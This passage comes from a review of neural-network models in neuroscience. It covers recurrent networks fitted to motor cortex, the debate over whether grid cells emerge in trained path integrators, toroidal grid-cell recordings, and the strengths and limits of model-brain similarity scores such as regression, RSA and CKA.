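where $C_y$ is the corresponding table for the target output. The first term comes from the theory of random networks and favours disordered activity. The second is large when the activity lacks the temporal patterns of the target, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Training a large network again would give the same $C$ but different single units, because each unit's response is a random draw from a distribution that $\gamma$ and the task determine.

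The theory was tested on networks that learned to produce one cycle of a sine wave, which they all did accurately. When the networks were left to run for four more cycles, those with a small $\gamma$ became chaotic and those with a large $\gamma$ kept oscillating. The theory predicted well which values of $\gamma$ led to each outcome.

Clark and colleagues then used recordings from a macaque that made 27 different reaching movements. They trained networks of 1,024 units to reproduce the activity of eight arm muscles. Nearly every value of $\gamma$ gave accurate results, so the researchers couldn't identify $\gamma$ from the muscles alone, but they could by comparing the networks with neurons recorded in the motor cortex. The match was poor when the recurrent connections stayed random and improved sharply as $\gamma$ rose. For most networks whose random connections were strong enough to cause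 chaos, the match peaked at a $\gamma$ of around 0.1. Larger values didn't improve it further and sometimes made it worse, by an amount that depended on which similarity score was used.

They conclude that the motor cortex may be largely random, with a small amount of learned structure. They suggest this is because learning a readout needs only local information, while changing recurrent connections usefully is hard for a brain. The evidence comes from one monkey and one task, and from simulations, since they could not yet solve the theory's equations for this task. Part of the networks' input came from the monkey's neural activity before each movement. This may have improved the match for every network, but it doesn't explain why some values of $\gamma$ did better than others.

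### How many networks to train, what to vary and what to report

The number of networks to train depends on how rare a mechanism the investigator is willing to miss. If one run in ten leads to a different mechanism, five runs have a 59 percent chance of missing it, 20 runs a 12 percent chance and 50 runs about half a percent. If all 50 runs lead to the same mechanism, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that other mechanisms turn up in fewer than 6 percent of runs. These figures apply only if the investigator analyses every network, and only to networks trained in the same way.

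Training more networks doesn't reveal the effect of a setting they all share. Clark and colleagues object to relying on random starting weights for this reason, and because the differences these weights produce shrink as networks grow. They doubt that such differences explain why individual brains vary so much, since brains are very large. It makes sense to train a batch of networks at each of several strengths of feature learning, and to vary the network size, the penalties and the output format. The investigator should hold feature learning constant when changing the size.

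Huang and colleagues suggest reducing the differences between networks when looking for a common mechanism, and increasing them when modelling differences between individuals. Using penalties to make networks more alike is risky, because the penalties may themselves produce the mechanism that the networks share.

Investigators should report how many networks they trained, how many failed, and how the rest varied, as well as how the best match behaved. For a fixed-point analysis, they should give the number of starting states and the threshold for $q$, and state whether they tested the role of the points, as Sussillo and Barak did by changing the size of the pulse. Testing the networks under conditions absent from training is also useful because it can distinguish networks that look the same on the task.

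Features that vary between networks are useful for planning experiments, because the brain can have only some of them. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* found that activity during the trained task partly predicts which kind of solution a network has, so ordinary recordings may help narrow down which solution the brain uses. A feature that every network has is a prediction about the brain, but it may result from something else the networks share, such as how the modeller specified the target output, rather than from the task.

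## Checking how far the modeller's choices produce the match: grid cells

The modeller's choice of target output has been most contentious in models of grid cells, the entorhinal neurons with hexagonal firing patterns. Several groups reported that networks trained to navigate develop grid cells without being designed to. Others replied that the modellers' choices had in effect produced them.

### Grid cells, modules and path integration

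A rat has only a few grid-cell modules. Cells in one module fire on lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted from one another so that together they cover the floor. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Other cells, called conjunctive cells, fire on a module's lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this layout suits path integration. Place cells make the update easy, because the active cell and the animal's step determine which cell comes next. However, every position needs its own cell. Cells with several irregularly placed fields could encode more positions in combination, but the circuit would have to learn separately what a step does to each combination.

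Modules avoid both problems. In a corridor with 60 positions, numbered from 0, three modules could have 3, 4 and 5 cells that take turns firing as the animal walks. At position 10, the active cells are 1, 2 and 0, the remainders after dividing 10 by 3, 4 and 5. Each position has a different combination of active cells, so twelve cells are enough to tell all 60 apart. A step to the right activates the next cell in each module, giving 2, 3 and 1, and the same rule works everywhere in the corridor.

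### The networks of 2018

In the usual training task, a network receives the speed and direction of a simulated animal and has to report its position. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 units to output the $x$ and $y$ coordinates, penalizing activity and the input and output weights. Some units came to respond at positions that formed a regular lattice. Others responded along a wall or in parallel bands, as some entorhinal neurons do.

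The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas real grid cells usually form hexagonal lattices even in a square box. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have usually been in rooms of several shapes, and suggested testing rats raised in a single square room.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported hexagonal grids in a larger network, whose outputs imitated place cells with simple bump-shaped (Gaussian) fields. The grid-like units were in a layer with heavy dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) later found, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. The network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated animal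 walked past where a wall had been, most units stayed at the values they had at the wall.

### How the target code produces hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons from a simple recurrent network with two changes. They used ReLU units, which can't have negative activity, and gave the target place cells a centre-surround shape, a bump with a shallow ring of negative activity around it. Their theory, first set out in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), explains the hexagons by the spatial frequencies in the target code.

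Along one dimension, a target place cell with a surround twice as wide as its centre has the tuning curve

$$p(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - a\exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{8\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $a$ is the strength of the surround. Like any such curve, it is a sum of waves. The wave with spatial frequency $k$ has a strength proportional to

$$\tilde p(k) = \exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2k^2}{2}\right) - 2a\exp\left(-2\sigma^2k^2\right).$$

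Without a surround ($a=0$), the strongest component is at $k=0$, a constant with no pattern. With $a = 1/2$, the two terms cancel at $k=0$ and the strength peaks at $k = 0.96/\sigma$, a wavelength of about $6.5\sigma$. On a flat floor, waves of this length can run in any direction, so the strongest frequencies form a ring.

The next step is to work out what a hidden unit should do to help produce these targets. Let $g$ be the unit's activity at every position, and let $P$ be the table of the place cells' activity at the same positions. Sorscher and colleagues reduce the problem to

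$$\min_g\; \lVert P - gg^\top P\rVert^2 + \sigma(g) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g^\top g = 1,$$

where $\sigma(g)$ is now a penalty on negative activity. The first term is smallest when $g$ consists of waves from the ring, and every mixture of them does about equally well. The penalty then chooses among the mixtures. Sorscher and colleagues proved that it favours three waves whose frequencies form an equilateral triangle, and the sum of three such waves is a hexagonal lattice.

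If we scale every pattern to a variance of 1, a single wave has a minimum of −1.41, and the sum of two perpendicular waves, which makes a square lattice, has a minimum of −2. The sum of three waves at 60 degrees to one another with their crests aligned, which makes a hexagonal lattice, has a minimum of −1.22, so it needs the smallest offset of the three to keep its activity from going negative.

The theory also covers the less regular patterns. If the target fields are wide compared with the arena, the ring is so small that only waves parallel to the walls fit, and the units form square lattices. If the fields are narrow and activity can be negative, nothing favours one mixture of waves over another, and the units form irregular patterns. Sorscher and colleagues saw the predicted patterns in three architectures, including a feedforward network that took place-cell activity as its input and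 did no path integration.

### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often path integration leads to grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres on each side, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, optimiser, loss, target code and starting weights. A network counted as having learned path integration if its position error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit exceeded a threshold on the grid score, which measures how well a unit's map matches itself when turned by 60 degrees.

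According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 percent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 percent of those had grid-like units. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that earlier papers used to get grids, so a wider sweep would probably have found a smaller share with grid-like units.

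Whether grids appeared depended almost entirely on the target code. Networks trained to output $x$ and $y$ coordinates, a distance and an angle, or Gaussian targets developed no grids. Grids appeared with one kind of centre-surround target, which Schaeffer and colleagues call a Difference-of-Softmaxes. It scales the centres to sum to 1 across the whole place-cell population, does the same for the surrounds, and then subtracts the surrounds from the centres.

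This normalisation determines which frequency dominates. In the one-dimensional example it corresponds to $a = 1/2$, where the constant component vanishes. Earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal amplitudes, which corresponds to $a = 1$. The constant component then has a strength of 1 and the best wave only 0.375, so no lattice should form. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code used the softmax version, and when they trained networks on the version described in the papers, they got no grids.

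Other amplitudes rarely worked either. In a dense sweep of the range where the theory allows lattices, one run out of 1,086 did better than the softmax targets, and two more runs with the same settings but different starting weights did poorly.

Modest changes to the width of the target fields could also make the grids disappear, and when grids did form, the width set their spacing. Each network developed a single module, so a modeller could get a second spacing only by training another network with different targets. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells, which vary in field size and often have several fields, the networks still tracked position accurately but no longer developed grids.

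### What the two sides disagree about

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that none of this contradicted their theory, since grids had appeared in just the cases where it predicted them. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, objected mainly that the theory concerns the frequencies in the targets and has nothing to do with path integration. Networks with no velocity input develop the same grids if they have the same targets.

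The two groups also disagreed about several results:

- The reply showed grids at target widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues swept from 8 to 20 centimetres, this time with networks as large as those in the reply, and again found that grids depended strongly on the width.
- The reply came with new code that produced square lattices from Gaussian targets. This code used a different architecture with 50 percent dropout. The lattices vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or the optimiser, while path integration remained good.
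- The theory holds that nonnegative activity favours hexagons over squares. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced tanh units with ReLU units, hexagonal scores rose, but square scores rose more.

The theory correctly identifies the shape of the targets as the main influence, but the reply's phrase "precisely when prior theory predicts" is too strong, because many networks that met the theory's conditions had no grids. The sweeps also show that training a network to path-integrate is not enough to give it grid cells. They don't rule out a link between real grid cells and path integration, because a brain has constraints that these networks lacked.

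Dorrell and Whittington are less troubled by the fine-tuning, because a brain could have the required parameters. They also object that real place cells don't have the inhibitory surround the theory needs, and that without path integration the theory produces lattices in two groups of orientations, 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed within a real module. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. So the task contributes the common orientation in these models, even though the hexagons come from the targets.

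### Modules from other objectives

Later models do without the special targets. One approach requires equal steps on the floor to produce equal changes in the population's activity,

$$\lVert g(x+\Delta x) - g(x)\rVert \approx s\lVert\Delta x\rVert,$$

where $g(x)$ is now the activity of the whole population at position $x$ and $s$ is a constant. This property, called conformal isometry, is the basis of *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023). Xu and colleagues had already shown that networks with Gaussian targets develop lattices when the loss includes this requirement, and don't when it is absent. But the requirement is another choice by the modeller, and it too favours a ring of frequencies. Dorrell and Whittington show that it penalises both very slow and very fast waves, so the explanation of the hexagons is much the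 same as before.

None of these models produces several modules unless the modeller builds them in. In *Actionable Neural Representations* (2023), Dorrell and colleagues derived several modules from a different objective. They required a fixed matrix for each movement to update the code correctly from every starting point,

$$g(x+\Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x) \quad\text{for all } x,$$

which forces the code to consist of a small number of waves. They also asked the code to keep different positions apart, with a penalty for each pair of positions proportional to

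$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is now a distance between activity patterns. Moving two patterns from a distance of $\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ lowers this penalty from 0.61 to 0.14. Moving them from $3\sigma$ to $4\sigma$ lowers it by only 0.01. The code therefore gains most by separating positions that it still confuses, and a second module does this well because its lattice repeats at different places. A penalty that is linear in similarity keeps rewarding the separation of positions that are already far apart, and a second module gains little.

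In 2023, Schaeffer, Fiete and others, who had criticised the earlier networks, also published a model that developed several modules. They trained a ReLU network without place-cell targets, using a similar separation penalty, a conformal term and a limit on the network's capacity.

Dorrell and Whittington then varied the choices systematically. They optimised a nonnegative code with few neurons, with and without the path-integration requirement and with both kinds of penalty:

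| Penalty for confusing positions | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in similarity | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

All four cases gave place cells when there were more neurons than positions. So in this framework, path integration is necessary but not sufficient for grids, and the number of neurons matters as much as the objective.

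This is a better argument than the 2018 results because it shows what happens when each ingredient is missing. It still leaves out conjunctive cells, which no model of this type has reproduced. Ordinary recurrent networks trained to path-integrate also seem to do it differently from the brain. In two studies that Dorrell and Whittington review, band-like units did the integrating, and the networks could still path-integrate without their grid units. Peer reviewers of their article objected that it overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration, which is hard to isolate in a rodent. They also objected that cells in a real module differ slightly in spacing and orientation. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down the claim about the evidence and to discuss the variation.

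### The attractor model and the torus

Continuous attractor networks, an older kind of model in which the modeller sets the connections by hand, predicted something that experimenters could not yet observe. The best-known one for grid cells is from Burak and Fiete's *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008). Such models are usually described as having neurons on an imaginary sheet, where each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away. This centre-surround wiring amplifies one band of frequencies, as the centre-surround targets do, and the activity settles into a hexagonal pattern of bumps. The pattern is equally stable anywhere on the sheet, so its location can store the animal's position.

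To integrate movement, the network has to shift the pattern, and conjunctive cells do this. A conjunctive cell that prefers northward movement receives input from grid cells with the same lattice and excites grid cells whose lattices lie slightly further north. When the animal walks north, these cells become more active than those that prefer southward movement, and the pattern shifts. The fly's heading circuit has a one-dimensional version of this arrangement.

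The hexagonal firing patterns are not evidence for the model, because the modellers chose the wiring to produce them. But the model also implies that a module's activity lies on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. When the animal walks one lattice spacing along an axis of the lattice, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The module's state therefore has two coordinates that each wrap round, as the two coordinates of a point on a torus do.

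Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for a torus using probes that record hundreds of neurons at once. They identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each in three rats. For each module, they reduced the activity to six principal components and placed a growing ball around every data point. As the balls merged, they counted the separate pieces, loops and cavities in the resulting shape and noted which ones lasted over a wide range of ball sizes. A torus has one piece, two independent loops and one cavity. All six modules showed exactly these features while the rats foraged in an open arena, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

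This result alone doesn't favour the attractor model, because any set of cells whose lattices are shifted copies of one another will trace out a torus as the animal explores, as *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) illustrates. An outside source could be driving their firing. Under the attractor model, connections among the cells should also keep their activity on the torus when the outside input changes or disappears.

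Gardner and colleagues tested this in two ways. On a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the lattices of single cells became distorted, but the torus remained and most cells kept their places on it. During sleep, when the animals were not exploring, they found the torus in five of the six modules in REM sleep and in four in slow-wave sleep. They found it in neither stage in one module, perhaps because they had recorded too few of its cells. Where the torus appeared, the correlation between the cells' firing maps on it and those from the open arena was about 0.8, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a torus even in head-fixed mice running on a wheel.

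The torus doesn't fully identify the wiring. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024) describes simulations in which attractors with different geometries produced similar grid maps. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that brain rhythms, which the basic attractor model omits, are key to making the torus appear. Dorrell and Whittington report that the connections Vollan and colleagues estimated from spike timing match the shifted pattern between conjunctive and pure grid cells, which supports the proposed wiring more directly.

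Sorscher and colleagues also found a torus in their trained networks, using Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point search. This torus could be a consequence of the grid tuning that the targets had already produced, so it is weaker evidence for the model than the sleep recordings are for attractors.

### A checklist for trained models

The dispute suggests some checks for anyone who finds brain-like units in a trained network:

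1. List the choices that the task doesn't dictate, such as the output format, the width and normalisation of the targets, the nonlinearity and the dropout. Vary each over the range that is plausible for the brain, even if the match holds only in a small part of it.
2. Train a control network on the same targets without the task. If it develops the same units, the task isn't what produced them.
3. Score smoothed random noise with the same measure, because noise can look surprisingly grid-like.
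4. Count the networks that solved the task without developing the feature.
5. Compare the code with the description in the paper. In this case a difference in normalisation decided whether grids appeared.
6. Give more weight to predictions that nobody built in. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who took no part in the 2022 study, told the McGovern Institute that "postdiction" is less powerful than prediction, because a network with many parameters can easily reproduce a known result.

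## Scoring the similarity of a model and a brain area

Most neurons in the visual cortex have no distinctive response pattern, such as a hexagonal lattice, that would be easy to recognise in a trained network. Researchers therefore show the same stimuli to a model and an animal and calculate how similar the responses are. There are several ways to calculate this, and they can give conflicting results for the same pair of populations.

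In the formulas below, $X$ is the table of the model's responses and $Y$ is the table of the neurons' responses. Each has one row per stimulus and one column per unit, with the mean of each column subtracted.

### Predicting neurons by linear regression

The practice of scoring task-trained networks against the visual cortex goes back to Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed macaques 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds and recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects. For each site, they found the weighted sum of a model's units that best fitted the responses to some of the images, and then tested its predictions on the others. Most later studies choose the weights $B$ by ridge regression, which minimises

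$$\lVert Y - XB\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert B\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ penalises large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new images, or its square.

No model can predict the random variation between trials, so researchers correct a model's score for it. Suppose that 64 percent of the variance in a neuron's averaged responses comes from the stimulus and the rest is noise. A perfect model would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ with the measured responses, a limit called the noise ceiling. A model with a measured correlation of 0.56 has a corrected correlation of $0.56/0.8 = 0.7$, so it explains 49 percent of the explainable variance.

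Yamins and colleagues tested thousands of small networks and found that those better at categorising the objects also tended to predict IT better. They then built a larger network that recognised objects about as well as people did. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7 percent in V4, the area that provides most of IT's input. The researchers used neural data only to fit the regression weights. A hypothetical model given only each object's category predicted IT much less well, so IT's sensitivity to category alone doesn't explain the network's score.

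Apart from the effect of the penalty, any invertible linear remixing of the model's units leaves the regression score unchanged. The score also measures only how well the model predicts the brain area, not the reverse. A model can contain thousands of features that the brain area lacks without lowering its score, because the regression can give them a weight of zero.

### Comparing the geometry of the responses

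Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting weights. For each pair of stimuli $i$ and $j$, the analyst calculates how different the population's responses are, usually as

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the pattern of activity across all units for stimulus $i$. Doing the same for the neurons gives a second table of differences, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. Some analysts use the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between patterns instead, which stays the same when the population code is rotated. A rotation can change the correlation version, because that version subtracts each pattern's average across neurons.

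Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representational similarity matrices themselves. In its linear form it is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

which equals the cosine of the angle between the matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ when each is written out as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotating a population nor multiplying all its activity by one number changes it. Unlike regression, it depends on how strongly each population represents each feature. A low score therefore doesn't show that two networks compute different functions, since Braun and colleagues changed a network's similarity matrix without changing its output.

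### Matching one neuron to another

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two populations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection. Permutation distance allows only a reordering of the neurons:

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \min_{R}\lVert X - YR\rVert_F, \qquad d_{\text{perm}} = \min_{P}\lVert X - YP\rVert_F.$$

The example of the rat and the lamp shows how much this matters. Code A is the modular code, and code B is the rotated code with 7.1 added to its first neuron's rate so that no rate is negative.

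| Condition | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, lamp off | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |
| East, lamp off | 10 | 0 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| West, lamp on | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| East, lamp on | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

The distance between "west, lamp off" and "east, lamp off" is 10 in both codes, and the other distances also match. RSA with Euclidean distances and CKA therefore both give a perfect score of 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. Linear regression also predicts either code perfectly from the other. But under the permutation measure, the best pairing matches the neurons in the order shown, and the neurons in each pair have a correlation of only 0.71. The permutation distance is 10.8, compared with 0 for identical codes.

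Finding out whether a circuit is modular or mixed requires permutation distance, because the other measures treat A and B as the same code. But it is hard to use on real recordings. It requires equal numbers of neurons, although a variant called soft matching relaxes this. Two electrodes in the same brain area also pick up different neurons, so even two samples from one animal may not match well.

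### Comparing how activity changes

The scores so far treat each response as a fixed pattern. In dynamical similarity analysis, which Huang and colleagues used to compare recurrent networks, the analyst fits a matrix $A$ to each system that maps its activity at one time step to its activity at the next, and then calculates

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\rVert_F,$$

where $C$ is a rotation or reflection. For the pair of linear circuits that had identical outputs but different wiring, this distance is 0.31. It is not zero because the change of coordinates that turns one circuit into the other isn't a rotation. So this measure can also separate circuits that do the same job.

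Dynamical similarity is the only one of these scores that concerns the steps of a computation. The others compare how two systems represent information, which is also part of an algorithm.

| Score | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A weighted sum of the model's units can reproduce the neurons' responses to stimuli like these | How strongly the model represents each feature, and what else it represents |
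| RSA and CKA | Both populations respond similarly to the same pairs of stimuli | The tuning of single neurons, and any weakly represented features |
| Procrustes | The populations have the same responses up to a rotation | The tuning of single neurons |
| Permutation | Single neurons have the same tuning | How the tuning arises and what later stages use it for |
| Dynamical similarity | Activity changes over time by a similar rule | Which variables the activity represents, and whether the rule comes from the circuit or its input |

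### Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true model of a brain area, so it is hard to check whether a score would pick it out. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with an artificial network that had the same architecture as one of six candidate models. Three candidates were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. The others were a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a vision transformer, which combines distant parts of the image using an operation called attention, and an MLP-Mixer, which combines them using fully connected layers. The target and the matching candidate had started training from different random weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where the two were identical. Conditions were much better than in a real experiment, with no noise and 3,000 recorded units per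 layer.

Linear regression ranked the correct architecture first for most layers, but ranked a wrong one first for several layers of three of the six targets. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, best matched CORnet-S, which does, so a researcher who trusted the score would have concluded that the target was recurrent. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, though some wrong candidates came close. Including all of the target's units widened its lead over them.

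Pictures of texture and noise separated the candidates less well than photographs or rendered objects did, even in the early layers. This is a concern because Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, used such pictures to score models of the early visual areas V1 and V2.

A neuroscientist is unlikely to have the brain's exact architecture among the candidates, and may only want to know whether the brain does something like convolution or something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets that were not among the candidates. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly for 15 of the target layers under CKA and 10 under regression. Individual scores overlapped for almost all layers, so the answer could depend on which examples of each type a researcher tested.

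The candidates were even harder to separate on actual recordings from macaques. Regression scores for V2, V4 and IT had a standard deviation below 0.03 across very different networks. V1 was the only area where some models clearly did better, and their designers had built in known properties of V1.

### When an easy feature dominates

A score can also be high because two systems share one prominent feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several features of an input and measured how strongly the hidden units represented each one. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains what the results mean for neuroscience.

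In one experiment, a network learned to output two features of its input perfectly. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to compute the easy feature, but the hard one required a very nonlinear calculation. Both outputs were linear readouts of the last hidden layer, yet the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5 percent. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

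A tenfold difference in variance is enough to make CKA misleading. Suppose a population represents two uncorrelated features, one with ten times the variance of the other. Its CKA is $10/\sqrt{101} = 0.995$ with a population that represents only the strong feature and $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.10$ with one that represents only the weak feature. RSA gave similarly lopsided results in the trained networks. A network that computed both features looked almost the same as one that computed only the easy feature, but very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled each other.

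Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features they learn early end up with more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features that are common in the training data also have an advantage. Most of the rest of the gap arises because networks can compute a nonlinear feature in different ways. For example, they can divide up the inputs of an exclusive-or problem in several ways, and no linear map converts the resulting responses into one another. Two networks that both compute the feature may therefore still not match.

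It isn't known whether brains have the same bias. If they do, a model could score well by sharing their easiest features, which might explain why such different architectures get similar scores. Changing the scoring method may not help much, because Lampinen and colleagues expect even soft matching to have this problem as long as it relies on correlations between units. Strong features are still relevant, though, since the easy feature did affect the network's output.

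### Where the scores stand

For several years after 2014, networks that recognised objects better also tended to match the brain better. But Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found on three benchmarks that the match with primate vision has levelled off, or in some cases worsened, as networks reached or passed human accuracy.

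Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, studied the plateau with over 600 networks and eight datasets from macaques and people. They fitted the regression score $S$ with the curve

$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha},$$

where $X$ is now the amount of training data, the computing power or the number of parameters, and $E$ is the level that the score approaches but never passes. The scores flattened out on all eight datasets. With little training, architecture made a large difference. CORnet-S did well and transformers did badly, but the gap narrowed as training increased, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. So the score says least about architecture for the very networks that match the brain best.

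Training the networks partly on neural recordings still raised the scores, but it also makes them partly data-fitted models. Using more recordings to fit the regression raised the scores the most. This doesn't change the network, so scores from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable.

### What a high score is evidence for

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that a model's good predictions are weak evidence that it works the way the brain does. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time shown on a mechanical clock, although the two work differently. Benchmarks usually average over images that vary in many ways at once, so the score doesn't show which property of the images produced the match.

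In simulations, Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the position of the patch gave away the category, and trained a network that learned to rely on the patches. When the distances between patch positions followed the distances between category responses in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the network's representational similarity analysis (RSA) score approached that of networks trained on ordinary photographs. Macaques do not recognise objects by such patches, so the high score reflected a confound in the images.

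Bowers and colleagues also question how reliable the rankings are. One network scored 0.783 on one V1 dataset and 0.245 on another, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.42 across models. The researchers would rather test models with controlled experiments that change one property at a time, which can reveal differences that a benchmark average can hide. For example, people shown a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture identify it as a cat, while many networks classify it by its texture.

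Defenders of the scores agree that the standard needs to be stricter. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should be as similar to brains as brains are to one another. The investigator chooses a score, calculates it between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal, and tests whether the two sets of values differ systematically. A complete model of an animal must also match its behaviour, and the results of controlled experiments can serve as one of the measures.

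Judged by the similarity between animals, models are closer to the target than the noise ceiling suggests. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 percent of that similarity in macaque IT and mouse visual cortex, but fall far short in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex. A model can pass this test more easily when the data are poor, because noise and small samples make the animals look less alike. Feather and colleagues accept this and regard a pass as a reason to collect data that are harder to match. Lampinen and colleagues raise a different problem. If two brains compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways, the measured similarity between them excludes that feature, so a model could match this similarity without computing the feature.

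Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, restrict how an analyst may map one population onto another. They look for the strictest kind of mapping that still works between real animals, then apply it from model to brain and from brain to model. Mapping from brain to model removes the advantage that a one-way regression gives to models with many extra features.

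*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compares each model with many brain areas at once. It uses 47 vision models and brain scans of ten people watching short videos. With regression, the best models matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual area, so the score could no longer separate them. With RSA, the models still had room to improve.

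Höfling and colleagues then took the model layer that best matched an area and calculated how well it matched all the other areas. A good model of V1 should match higher areas less well than it matches V1. One person's V1 activity gives a characteristic profile of high and low scores across another person's brain, and these profiles were consistent between people. No model reproduced them as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores, did badly on this test for most areas. They conclude that a model can predict responses well without being a good account of how the brain produces them.

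Another approach is to choose stimuli on which the models disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for comparing neural networks as models of human recognition. If one network classifies an image as a 3 and another as a 7, a person's answer counts against at least one of them, whereas a clear picture of a 3 wouldn't show which network is better.

The same logic saves recording time. Suppose that a neuron's response has a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second across trials. If two models' predictions differ by 1 spike per second, the difference reaches twice the standard error after about $(2 \times 5/1)^2 = 100$ trials. If they differ by 10 spikes per second, one trial is enough. The stimuli can also target a particular mechanism. Han and colleagues suggest measuring whether distant parts of an image affect each other's responses, which could distinguish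 a network with only local connections from a densely connected one. Such a test can rule out a candidate, but if all the candidates are wrong, it may only identify the least wrong one.

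## Fitting a model of the mechanism directly to recordings

When researchers compare a network with a brain area, they have usually trained it on something other than neural data, such as recognising objects. To build a data-fitted model, they instead write down a general form for the mechanism and adjust its parameters until the model reproduces the recorded activity. They then study the fitted model as a stand-in for the circuit.

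### Hidden variables and how to fit them

Most of these models describe a large population with a few hidden variables, also called latent variables. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*, write the general form, apart from an optional term for past activity, as

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, u_t, \epsilon_t), \qquad y_t \sim \mathcal{P}(g(x_t)).$$

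Here $x_t$ is the hidden state, $u_t$ is the input from outside the circuit and $\epsilon_t$ is noise. The function $g$ turns the hidden state into an expected firing rate for each neuron, and the recorded spikes $y_t$ vary randomly around those rates. The modeller most wants to know $f$, the rule by which the state changes. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), a set of simulated datasets for testing such models, treats $f$, $g$ and the hidden activity as part of the algorithm, and the recorded activity as part of the implementation.

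In the simplest case $f$ is linear:

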